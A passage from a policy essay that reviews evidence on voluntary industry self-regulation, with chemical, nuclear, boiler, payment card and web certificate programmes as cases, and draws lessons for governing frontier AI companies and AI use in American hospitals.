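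The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and heavily dependent on chemicals, and they tended to pollute more than similar companies that stayed out. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members from 1990 to 1996. A stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies found no statistically significant difference, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left during those years, so it could easily have missed an effect in either direction. Neither analysis gave any sign that members improved faster.

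The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could still have truthfully reported great progress. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at roughly their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved.

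### Allowing for who joins

The larger difficulty is that companies that join a programme might have behaved differently from non-members even without it. Suppose that companies with old plants join to learn from others. Without the programme they would cut emissions by 2 per cent a year, while companies outside it, with newer plants, cut theirs by 5 per cent. If the programme doubles the members' rate to 4 per cent, they still lag behind, and a simple comparison makes a useful programme look harmful. Now suppose instead that the members had already planned to cut emissions by 7 per cent a year. The programme could have no effect and still appear to add 2 percentage points to their rate. Adjusting for size and sector doesn't solve this, because researchers can't observe a company's plans or every relevant feature of its plants.

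Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, therefore looked for something that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. They used conditions at the company's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Differences in membership that arise this way are a bit like the result of a lottery, so researchers can check whether pollution differs with membership.

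The method assumes that Dow doesn't learn something from cleaning up in New Jersey that makes it much cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically. They needed a different approach for companies with only one plant, so they used facts such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

The final version of their study, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of cuts. An earlier version, with fewer plants, had mostly found no effect, although some of its analyses showed members' air pollution per employee rising by 7 to 9 per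 cent. The size of the increase is therefore rather uncertain. The pollution code was meant to reduce pollution, but neither version found that membership did so on average.

If membership did raise pollution, moral hazard is a likely reason. King and Lenox add that pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through the industry's reputation, which a trade association can protect by working on public opinion as well as by cutting pollution. A fishermen's union has to deal with overfishing directly, because overfishing reduces its members' own catch.

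### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers found a much better result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years, again correcting for who joined. They counted serious accidents, meaning those that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 of these accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

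This is the best evidence that an industry code without penalties can reduce harm, though the two estimates differ widely. A likely reason the pollution results differ is that a company bears much of the damage from an explosion at its own plant, which kills its employees and halts production, whereas its neighbours bear most of the damage from emissions. Companies that already want to prevent explosions may only need to learn how, and Responsible Care offered them workshops and detailed practices. For AI, this suggests that a consortium's advice may do more to stop a company's coding agent from deleting the company's own files than to prevent harm to strangers.

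### Adding outside auditors

As regulation tightened, the share of the American Responsible Care programme that went beyond legal requirements fell from 87 per cent in 1988 to 25 per cent by 2002, according to Quality Digest. The programme's members argued fiercely over whether to let outsiders certify them, and the association decided to require it. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new system. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years. The first round of audits ran from 2005 to the end of 2007. The auditors certify that a company has a system for setting and meeting environmental goals, but they don't require any particular level of emissions.

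In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King credits the chemical industry with responding constructively to his and Lenox's study. After some initial resistance, it added outside verification and a way to discipline members. He writes that their more recent research "seems to suggest" a positive effect. Members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the generation of toxic chemicals, and the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public concern.

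This evidence is weaker than it seems. The paper on management systems came out in 2005, the year certification began, so it can't have measured the effects of certification. A rise in share prices shows that investors were reassured, but they could be reassured without any fall in pollution.

Later studies that tested certification directly had disappointing results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of their paper, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, looked at 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

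Certification may have come too late to have much effect, since by then the law already required most of what members had promised. Checking companies' procedures for setting goals may also have been the wrong test, since a company with an excellent procedure can still set easy goals.

Outside audits have worked better in another programme. In *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, Toffel found that ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, attracted companies that were already cleaner than others, and that they improved further after adopting it. Like Responsible Care's audits, ISO 14001's check management systems, so what the audits cover can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps it matters that companies had to pass an audit before they could use the ISO 14001 certificate, whereas Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that had already joined under easier rules.

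### Reviews of many programmes

One industry's experience could be unusual. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, reviewed research on voluntary environmental programmes, mostly run by governments. They start from Borck and Coglianese's earlier formula, in which a programme's effect is the number of participants times their average improvement. If one in twenty companies of similar size joins and cuts its pollution by 10 per cent, total pollution falls by only half a per cent.

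Programmes without penalties tend to attract few participants and to change their behaviour only slightly. Performance Track, which the US Environmental Protection Agency treated as its flagship programme, had about 575 members at its peak, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that could have applied. Some members, though officially recognised as environmental leaders, broke more rules or released more toxic chemicals than the average for their sector. The benefits found for ISO 14001 are also small. In Potoski and Prakash's study, certification shortened the time in breach of the law by only about a week on average. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes can be a modest supplement to regulation, and that they work best when companies face the threat of a mandatory rule.

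Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University pooled results for more than 30,000 firms and found that companies in voluntary programmes did worse than companies outside them, according to the trade magazine Environmental Protection (2008). However, pooling studies doesn't correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't, unless the original studies did so.

The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a British conservation charity, examined 161 voluntary schemes from several countries, including some outside environmental policy, for its report *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015). The charity scored schemes on how ambitious their targets were, whether they met them and how many eligible companies took part. It judged that 82 per cent did poorly on at least one of these measures. Of the schemes with enough information on results, 64 per cent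 missed most of their targets.

The RSPB campaigns for environmental laws and wrote the scoring rules itself, so its judgement of which targets are ambitious deserves some caution. Its comparison between schemes is more useful. Of the schemes that operated alongside regulation or taxes, or under a credible threat of regulation, 34 per cent avoided a low score on every measure assessed, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. The RSPB also admits that it couldn't tell whether the vast majority of schemes had caused the changes it observed.

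*When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that members' environmental performance depended on how rigorous the programme's rules were. This is more encouraging for code designers than the Responsible Care studies are, although 23 programmes is a fairly small number to compare.

### Harms that nobody has to report

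The early Responsible Care programme was much like the voluntary codes for AI. The White House accord also specifies controls that companies should have but sets no targets for reducing harm. In both cases, adverse selection is a risk and competition law restricts how companies can punish their rivals. The studies of the chemical industry therefore give reason to doubt that signing an AI code makes a company safer than its competitors.

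But researchers could do those studies only because American law created a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report their emissions of a listed chemical if they make or process 25,000 pounds of the chemical in a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The register covers companies inside and outside Responsible Care, and it began before the American programme did. King and Lenox thought an investigation like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries.

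Most harms from AI leave no such record. Suppose one hospital has signed an AI code and another, of the same size, has not. The first makes 50 harmful errors involving AI in a year, and its staff notice 30. The second makes 80, but its staff aren't looking for them and notice 16. Anyone comparing the hospitals' own figures would conclude that the code had nearly doubled errors. King and Lenox worried about a milder version of this problem, in which members of Responsible Care looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

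Voluntary reporting can also make companies look better than they are. Coglianese and Nash cite research on a US Department of Energy greenhouse gas register that let participants choose what to report. Some reported reductions while their total emissions were rising. When an AI company discloses an incident, as OpenAI did after the July hack, outsiders learn something about that company but can't tell whether a competitor that discloses less is any safer.

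A practitioner body could require its members to report, as the Canadian chemical association did in 1993. The association added outside verification a year later. Moffet and colleagues report that members' emissions other than carbon dioxide fell by 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999, even though their output grew. They attribute only part of the fall to Responsible Care, because government programmes and legal limits also contributed. Members accounted for more than 90 per cent of Canada's chemical manufacturing capacity, so there were very few other companies to compare them with.

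The effect of codes for frontier AI companies is also hard to measure. Few similar companies are outside the White House accord, so researchers have little to compare its signatories with. Even with perfect records, they would struggle to separate the accord's effect from that of new technology, lawsuits or public anger over the same months.

Hospitals would be much easier to study, because there are thousands of them and they adopt AI codes and certificates at different times. Researchers could compare early adopters with later ones if both recorded AI errors in the same way and tracked how often they used the tools. Hospitals would need to start keeping these records before adopting a code or certificate, because nobody can later count errors that went unnoticed.

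## What has enforced voluntary rules where no regulator did

Members of Responsible Care had little to lose by breaking its rules. In four other industries, the people who wrote the rules had no legal power, but a company that ignored them could lose its insurance, its ability to take card payments or the trust of every major web browser. The state also backed the rules in two of the four, nuclear power and steam boilers, so those two are weaker evidence for private enforcement.

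### Nuclear plants and their peers

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* that before the accident each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". The accident showed the utilities that one badly run plant could threaten them all.

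The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority over its members. It sets objectives that go beyond the minimum that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires and lets each utility decide how to meet them, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to see whether oil companies should copy them. INPO sent about 20 inspectors to each nuclear plant every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that inspection only. They spent two weeks reviewing the plant's data and two weeks on site. INPO matched industry salaries so that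 it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the plants with a 1. One chief executive said this made "the whole top level of the utility industry" concentrate on whoever was doing badly.

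The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covered damage at the plants themselves, also charged less for sites with top grades. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would quickly have discussed dropping its coverage.

### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Austin, an executive at Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant, sent the NRC a confidential letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the events there (Austin, 1988). In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and told the chief executive. A year later they rated the plant 5, and in October 1986 they improved its rating to 4.

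The company had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' behaviour, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The company's own investigation heard allegations that nearly all the control-room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months.

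The oil spill commission says that INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, but according to Pate's letter, the engineers' reports did. INPO had correctly identified weak management more than two years earlier, yet it hadn't discovered how bad things were in the control room and had just raised the plant's grade. The commission also says that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but it evidently didn't in the 1980s, since Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after getting one.

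INPO had more influence after the shutdown. A panel of industry executives told Philadelphia Electric that it was blaming the operators for failures at head office. Pate then wrote to a committee of the company's board that the plant was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and asked that copies go to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The company's president resigned on 3 February 1988, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The following month the company announced that its chairman would retire, according to NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*.

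INPO helped to remove the managers, but the NRC shut down the reactors. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for replacement power and changes to the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's fine, a record at the time, was only $1.25 million. INPO has sometimes persuaded companies to close plants without an order. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that during INPO's first 15 years, some companies shut plants or delayed opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

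American nuclear plants became safer. The oil spill commission reports a sharp fall in automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in its measure of collective radiation accidents compared with the 1980s. But the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, and operators were gaining experience. The commission says only that INPO "does appear to have helped", which seems about right. It also notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough and questioned its impartiality, since the industry funds it.

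INPO keeps its reports confidential. Its officials told GAO that publishing them would make utilities defensive and less candid. But over two years, the NRC chose not to issue about a dozen public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC also cut one type of special inspection from ten in 1981 to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. Private enforcement therefore replaced some public oversight, although these inspections were a small part of the NRC's total.

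AI companies would find it hard to copy INPO. A utility in Pennsylvania could help one in Georgia without losing customers to it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same business. The oil spill commission anticipated a similar problem among oil companies, which might not want rivals' staff to see their technology.

### Who made boilers safer

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to an insurer's records quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the number of explosions at 159, so even the starting point is uncertain. (ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded that year.)

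The records came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It was founded the year after a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, and its inspectors set high standards for how manufacturers built boilers, according to Design World. An insurer that has to pay for explosions has reason to inspect boilers carefully. It can refuse to cover an owner who won't let the inspector in, but it has no power over an owner who goes without insurance.

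In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* recounts that the state appointed a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908. ASME set up its own committee in 1911 and published a 114-page code in 1915. Today 49 states and every Canadian province have written parts of the code into law, according to ASME.

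State inspectors then formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. An early official, C.O. Myers, called it the code committee's "enforcement body" and summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". Insurers were inspecting boilers decades before the code came out, and Massachusetts published its boiler rules seven years before it. The engineers contributed a detailed text that other states could adopt instead of writing their own. The code's authority also made it worth abusing, as when people on an ASME committee used it against a rival manufacturer in the 1970s.

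Nobody knows how many explosions the code prevented. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to the code "outstanding" but gives no figures. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors counted 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996, but these include minor failures, so they aren't comparable to the 170 explosions of 1880. Boilers would probably have become safer without the code, through better steel and more insurance inspections. Factories also switched from steam engines to electric motors, which left fewer boilers to explode.

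A fair test would compare explosions per thousand boilers in states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to think the code prevented many explosions caused by bad construction, since it set specific construction rules that inspectors could check. It could do less about people who run a sound boiler badly. In 2000, human error caused almost 90 per cent of reported accidents, according to Plumbing & Mechanical's *Boiler, Pressure Vessel Accidents Up 24 Percent In 2000* (2001).

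### Card payments and the power of a contract

As criminals began stealing card numbers from shops' computers in bulk, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks each ran their own security programme. In 2004 they agreed on a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and two years later they founded a council to maintain it. Many of the standard's rules are very specific. For example, a shop mustn't keep a card's printed security code once the payment has gone through.

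The standard binds shops through a chain of contracts, one between the shop and the bank that handles its card payments, and another between that bank and Visa. If hackers steal card data from a shop that broke the standard, Visa can charge the bank, which recovers the money from the shop. After hackers broke into the computers of the American retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million, which the banks recovered from Genesco. Genesco then sued Visa to get the money back. In principle, a shop that persistently breaks the rules can also lose the ability to take cards, which few shops could survive.

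Detection is the weak part of the system. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, but most small shops assess themselves by questionnaire. An assessment also describes a company only at the time of the visit. Verizon, which sells security assessments, found that the share of organisations meeting every requirement when it checked them partway through the year fell from 55 per cent in 2016 to 28 per cent in 2019.

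Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for thousands of businesses, passed its assessment in 2008. Hackers were inside its systems that year and stole the details of more than 100 million cards. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies in March 2009, but let it keep processing payments and restored it within about two months. Cutting Heartland off would have hurt the businesses that relied on it. A penalty that disruptive isn't very credible against a large company, and the same would be true of a threat to withdraw an AI model used by thousands of hospitals and firms.

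A Visa executive said in 2009 that no company had turned out to be compliant with the payment card security standard at the time it was breached. This isn't strong evidence that the standard works, because investigators look much harder at a company after a breach than assessors do beforehand, and almost any large company will have broken one of the hundreds of detailed requirements. To learn whether the standard works, researchers would have to inspect companies that hadn't suffered a breach just as thoroughly.

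### Browsers and website certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital file in which an issuer vouches that the site belongs to the bank. An issuer can generally vouch for any site, so one careless issuer can put users of every site at risk. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch issuer, DigiNotar, and created a false certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

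Certificate issuers, also called certification authorities (CAs), and browser makers write common rules in a consortium called the CA/Browser Forum. Its baseline rules, first adopted in 2011, include how an issuer must check who controls a website. The forum doesn't punish anyone. Browser makers decide individually which issuers to trust, as DigiCert, itself an issuer, explains.

Breaches are unusually easy to find. Issuers record their certificates in public logs, which anyone can search for mistakes, and Chrome rejects new certificates without proof that they were logged. Browser makers also get regular audit reports, and issuers have to explain their errors on an open forum where anyone can question them. In the earlier example of ten firms and a customer, compliance collapsed when the customer caught too few breaches, and public logs make that much less likely.

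The penalty is severe even for a large issuer. In 2017 Google's engineers concluded that Symantec, then one of the biggest certificate issuers, had improperly issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated. Google set a timetable for withdrawing trust in Symantec's certificates in stages, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (June 2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. From 12 November, Chrome would show a full-page warning to anyone visiting a site with a new Entrust certificate. Certificates issued before then would keep working until they expired, so Entrust's customers had time to switch. Apple and Mozilla set their own cut-off dates later in November, according to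 DigiCert, a competitor that stood to gain some of Entrust's customers.

In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blamed its errors on misreading the forum's requirements and said that its attempt to fix them had led to further errors unrelated to security. Early in 2025, it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor.

Google could carry out this threat because customers had plenty of other issuers to choose from, whereas Visa would have had to disrupt thousands of businesses to cut off Heartland. These cases are good evidence that an outsider can make a voluntary rule binding without a regulator. They are weaker evidence that the rules prevent harm, because Google punished issuers for breaking rules and promises without having to show that anyone had been attacked as a result.

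Browser makers can also go beyond the rules the forum has agreed. In 2019 its members voted on whether to limit certificates to about a year. The browser makers voted in favour, but most issuers voted against, so the proposal failed. Apple then announced that its browser would reject certificates that lasted longer, and issuers had to comply. The shorter limit was probably good for security, but a single company imposed it, and no court or legislature had a say in it.

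### How a court uses a voluntary standard

In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard a radio forecast and taken shelter. The two tugs had no working radio, and their owner argued that most tug companies didn't supply one. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is often a good measure of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. An adequate radio was cheap and would have kept the barges out of the storm.

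In a later case, Hand gave a rough formula, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm the accident would do. Suppose that testing an AI tool on local data would cost a hospital $20,000 and remove a 2 per cent chance of an error that does $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $40,000, so under Hand's formula the hospital should run the test even if no other hospital does.

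A written standard helps an injured person prove what a careful organisation would have done. In 1965 the Supreme Court of Illinois heard the case of a college football player who lost a leg after a hospital treated his fracture badly. The hospital argued that the jury should judge it only by what other hospitals in the area did. The court disagreed and allowed the jury to consider the standards of the body now called the Joint Commission, as well as state rules and the hospital's own bylaws.

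The Joint Commission's guidance on AI could be evidence in the same way. So could the radiologists' advice to test tools locally, even though the American College of Radiology says that its practice parameters aren't meant to set a legal standard of care. Breaking a code isn't automatically negligent, and a hospital that follows the code can still lose if the code requires too little. That gives practitioner bodies a reason to keep their standards up to date. But a body may write vaguer standards if it fears, as some Canadian chemical companies did, that they will be used in court.

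### Insurers and buyers of AI

Boiler insurers inspected boilers because they expected to pay for explosions, but some insurers are now trying to avoid covering harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion puts some pressure on a company because it has to bear its own losses. But the insurer no longer has any reason to check how the company uses AI, and people harmed by AI may find that nobody can compensate them.

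The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, is trying something closer to the boiler model. It publishes an audit standard for AI agents and arranges insurance for companies whose agents pass. An audit can find a breach before anyone gets hurt, and the insurer can raise the price or refuse cover. That matters a great deal to a small company whose customers insist on insurance, but much less to the largest developers, which can absorb ordinary losses themselves and whose worst possible losses may be too big for any insurer. Insurers also lack good data because most AI errors go unrecorded, whereas Hartford could count boiler explosions.

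Buyers can withhold revenue, and they can write a voluntary standard into a contract, as the card networks did. The US government has written its own rules into contracts. Guidance from the White House budget office in 2025 requires new federal AI contracts to bar suppliers from training their commercial models on non-public government data without consent. An agency would find it very hard to tell whether a supplier had broken this rule. A buyer can see how a model performs in the buyer's own work, but not how the developer trained it or tested it for dangerous abilities, unless the contract gives an auditor access.

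A single buyer has limited influence over a company with millions of customers. The card networks solved this by all imposing the same standard, so a shop couldn't avoid it by changing banks. Hospitals or banks could likewise agree to buy only AI tools that had passed a particular test, though they would need legal advice, because competition law can treat such an agreement as a boycott.

### Model hosts and app stores

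Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which host AI models for other businesses, are the closest equivalent to browser makers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use, such as limiting how many requests a customer can make or switching a model off. It finds that ten could serve as a main means of control for a hosting platform, seven for a national regulator and only one for companies regulating themselves.

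A cloud host can meter every request that passes through it, add its own filters and cut off a customer or a model. Google's cloud service, for instance, runs its own check for child abuse images on pictures that customers send to Anthropic's Claude. A host can therefore detect many kinds of misuse, and most AI businesses need access to a host's computers. But it can't tell from a customer's requests whether a developer skipped a safety review before release. It also enforces its own terms, so it will enforce a practitioner body's code only if it adopts that code.

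Cloud companies that host AI models have conflicts of interest too. Google sells its own models alongside Anthropic's, and Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Google lost very little when Chrome dropped Entrust, but a cloud company that dropped a leading model would lose revenue and perhaps some of the value of its investment.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) can run it on their own hardware without a host. Ansari calls this the limitation that no platform control can overcome. Certificates don't have this gap, because an issuer can't make Chrome accept a certificate by using its own hardware.

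Apple and Google can also remove apps from their stores, which would immediately hurt a consumer AI company. Since late 2025, Apple's rules have required apps to get users' permission before sharing their personal data with outside AI services. Apple's reviewers can check whether an app asks for permission, but they can't see what happens to the data on a company's servers. A company whose app is removed can still offer its chatbot through a website.

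### Lawsuits

Lawsuits can take money from a company of any size, and courts can order it to stop a practice. In American cases, plaintiffs can also demand internal emails and test results, which is an unusual way to detect violations. The class action over OpenAI's July hack could reveal more about the company's security checks than any voluntary report would.

But all this happens after the harm, and only if someone knows that AI caused it and can afford to sue. A traveller who gets wrong refund advice from an airline's chatbot can save a screenshot, but a job applicant whom a screening tool rejects may never learn that the tool existed. A court can penalise a lawyer for an invented citation because the mistake is in a document in front of the judge, whereas experts may need months to establish a flaw in a model.

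The threat of a lawsuit could also give the other enforcers more reason to act. An insurer that expects to pay damages has a reason to demand an audit, and a hospital that expects to be sued has a reason to demand one from its supplier. The insurer has less reason to do so if its policy excludes those damages, and the developer faces less pressure if its contracts make the customer bear all the losses.

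### Who would check the AI companies

Except for hosts, all of these enforcers depend heavily on someone else to tell them what happens inside an AI company. Ansari finds that industry self-regulation has no trusted verifier, and it is the only arrangement in the study that rules out some verification methods altogether. The three it rules out would use secure hardware or cryptography to prove facts about a model in use, such as which model a company is running. Such a proof is useful only if an independent authority vouches for it, and companies that set and check their own rules can't be that authority.

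This is partly a matter of definition, because Ansari counts an arrangement as self-regulation only if it has no independent certifier. Ansari acknowledges that a consortium with accredited laboratories or outside auditors might score better. One person also assigned all the ratings for how the methods suit each arrangement. So the study doesn't show that an industry can't create a trusted verifier. INPO came fairly close to being one. It had its own expert staff, and its inspectors didn't work for the company they were inspecting, although its members paid for it.

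Several methods that could help aren't ready either. According to Ansari, data centres already have the hardware needed to prove which model is running, but cloud companies don't yet offer such proofs to customers who use a model over the internet. Ansari considers this mainly a product decision and no longer a research problem. If cloud companies offered the proofs, a hospital could confirm that the model answering its doctors was the version an auditor had tested, but not whether the auditor had tested it well.

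The White House accord calls for an independent auditor, so in principle it goes beyond what Ansari means by self-regulation. But INPO's findings mattered because they went to people who could act on them, including other chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the NRC. If the accord's auditors report only to the audited company and its board, insurers, customers and hosts will know little more than they do now. The signatories could change that without a new law by agreeing to send each audit report to their insurers and largest customers, in confidence if necessary.

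## Voluntary AI governance in hospitals

American hospitals have much of what frontier AI companies lack, including a consortium's guidance on using AI and an inspector with decades of experience that offers to check whether they use it responsibly. They also use many AI tools that no regulator has reviewed. If a practitioner body can fill a gap in the law anywhere, it should be able to do so in hospitals.

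### Tools that no regulator reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A program that looks for bleeding on head scans is a device, for example, and its developer normally needs the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition, including software for billing, scheduling and other administration, and some software that advises doctors. The advisory software is exempt only if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and it lets the doctor see the basis for its advice and judge it independently.

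Much of the AI used in hospitals is not regulated as a medical device. Software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded conversation usually isn't, although a wrong dose in the notes could hurt someone. Other tools are close to the boundary. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, provided hundreds of hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without FDA review. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients. Epic later revised the model, but hospitals that had never tested the original on their own patients could not have known how well it worked for them.

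The rules for generative AI are still unsettled. In October 2026, the American Hospital Association sent the FDA recommendations on possible frameworks for devices that use it, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Even when the FDA has authorised a tool, a hospital's own patients may differ from those in the developer's tests, and often nobody outside the hospital checks whether the difference matters.

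### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has done more than any other consortium to fill this gap. By its own count, it has nearly 3,000 member organisations, including health systems, patient groups, technology companies and start-ups. Membership is open to anyone, so it does not on its own show that a hospital uses AI carefully.

In 2024 CHAI was preparing to certify a network of "assurance laboratories" that would test AI models independently of the companies that made them. Republican members of Congress objected, partly because they thought the scheme would favour the large companies in the coalition. The programme CHAI later developed with the Joint Commission, the hospital accreditor, does not test products.

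Hospitals get CHAI's "model card" instead of a laboratory result. The card is a standard form on which a developer describes a model's known risks, biases and limitations. A hospital with many elderly patients could learn from it that the developer trained the model mostly on younger, healthier people, and could ask about this before buying. But the developer fills in the card, and a hospital can't learn from it how much worse the model will do on its own wards. A large teaching hospital can find that out for itself, but a small rural hospital often can't, so it probably had the most to gain from the laboratories.

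### What the guidance asks of hospitals

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025, sets out seven elements of responsible use. Under the guidance, a hospital should have someone in charge of AI and report regularly to its board. It should also protect patients' privacy, secure their data, monitor its tools, report safety events, assess risk and bias, and train its staff. The guidance applies to scheduling, billing and note-writing tools as well as diagnostic ones, so it covers far more than the FDA regulates.

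The advice includes practical steps for buying and monitoring AI tools. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. The contract should specify who monitors the tool afterwards. Hospitals should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork, and vendors should warn hospitals of updates that might require an extra check.

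But the guidance sets no minimum sample for a local test and no error rate at which a hospital should stop using a tool. It recommends addressing bias "when possible" and validating tools "regularly", but doesn't specify how often, so a hospital that checked its sepsis model once every three years could argue that it was complying.

CHAI published more detailed playbooks in June 2026. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, more than 100 healthcare organisations helped to develop them, including academic medical centres and community health centres. The playbooks define baseline controls in eight areas, such as risk assessment and the management of outside suppliers, but each hospital interprets the controls for its own circumstances. That flexibility is reasonable, since a 20-bed hospital can't run the same programme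 as a university medical centre. However, it makes it harder for an outsider to say that a hospital has fallen short.

Under the guidance, hospitals should also report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, which would share the lessons without naming the hospital. Hospitals can send such reports to ECRI, for example, a non-profit patient safety organisation that opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). If an update makes a note-writing tool start leaving out allergies, other hospitals could learn of the problem from one hospital's report.

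Anonymous reports are much less useful for judging the hospitals themselves, because nobody can use them to compare hospitals that follow the guidance with those that don't. The nuclear industry's institute also kept its findings confidential, but it showed every chief executive the grades of every plant. The hospital guidance doesn't require a hospital with a bad record to disclose it to other hospitals.

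The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI defend voluntary reporting partly by saying it will "reduce the potential for stifling regulatory burden". They evidently hope to avoid new rules, but this doesn't show that any legislator or regulator has held back because of the guidance.

### What the certification checks

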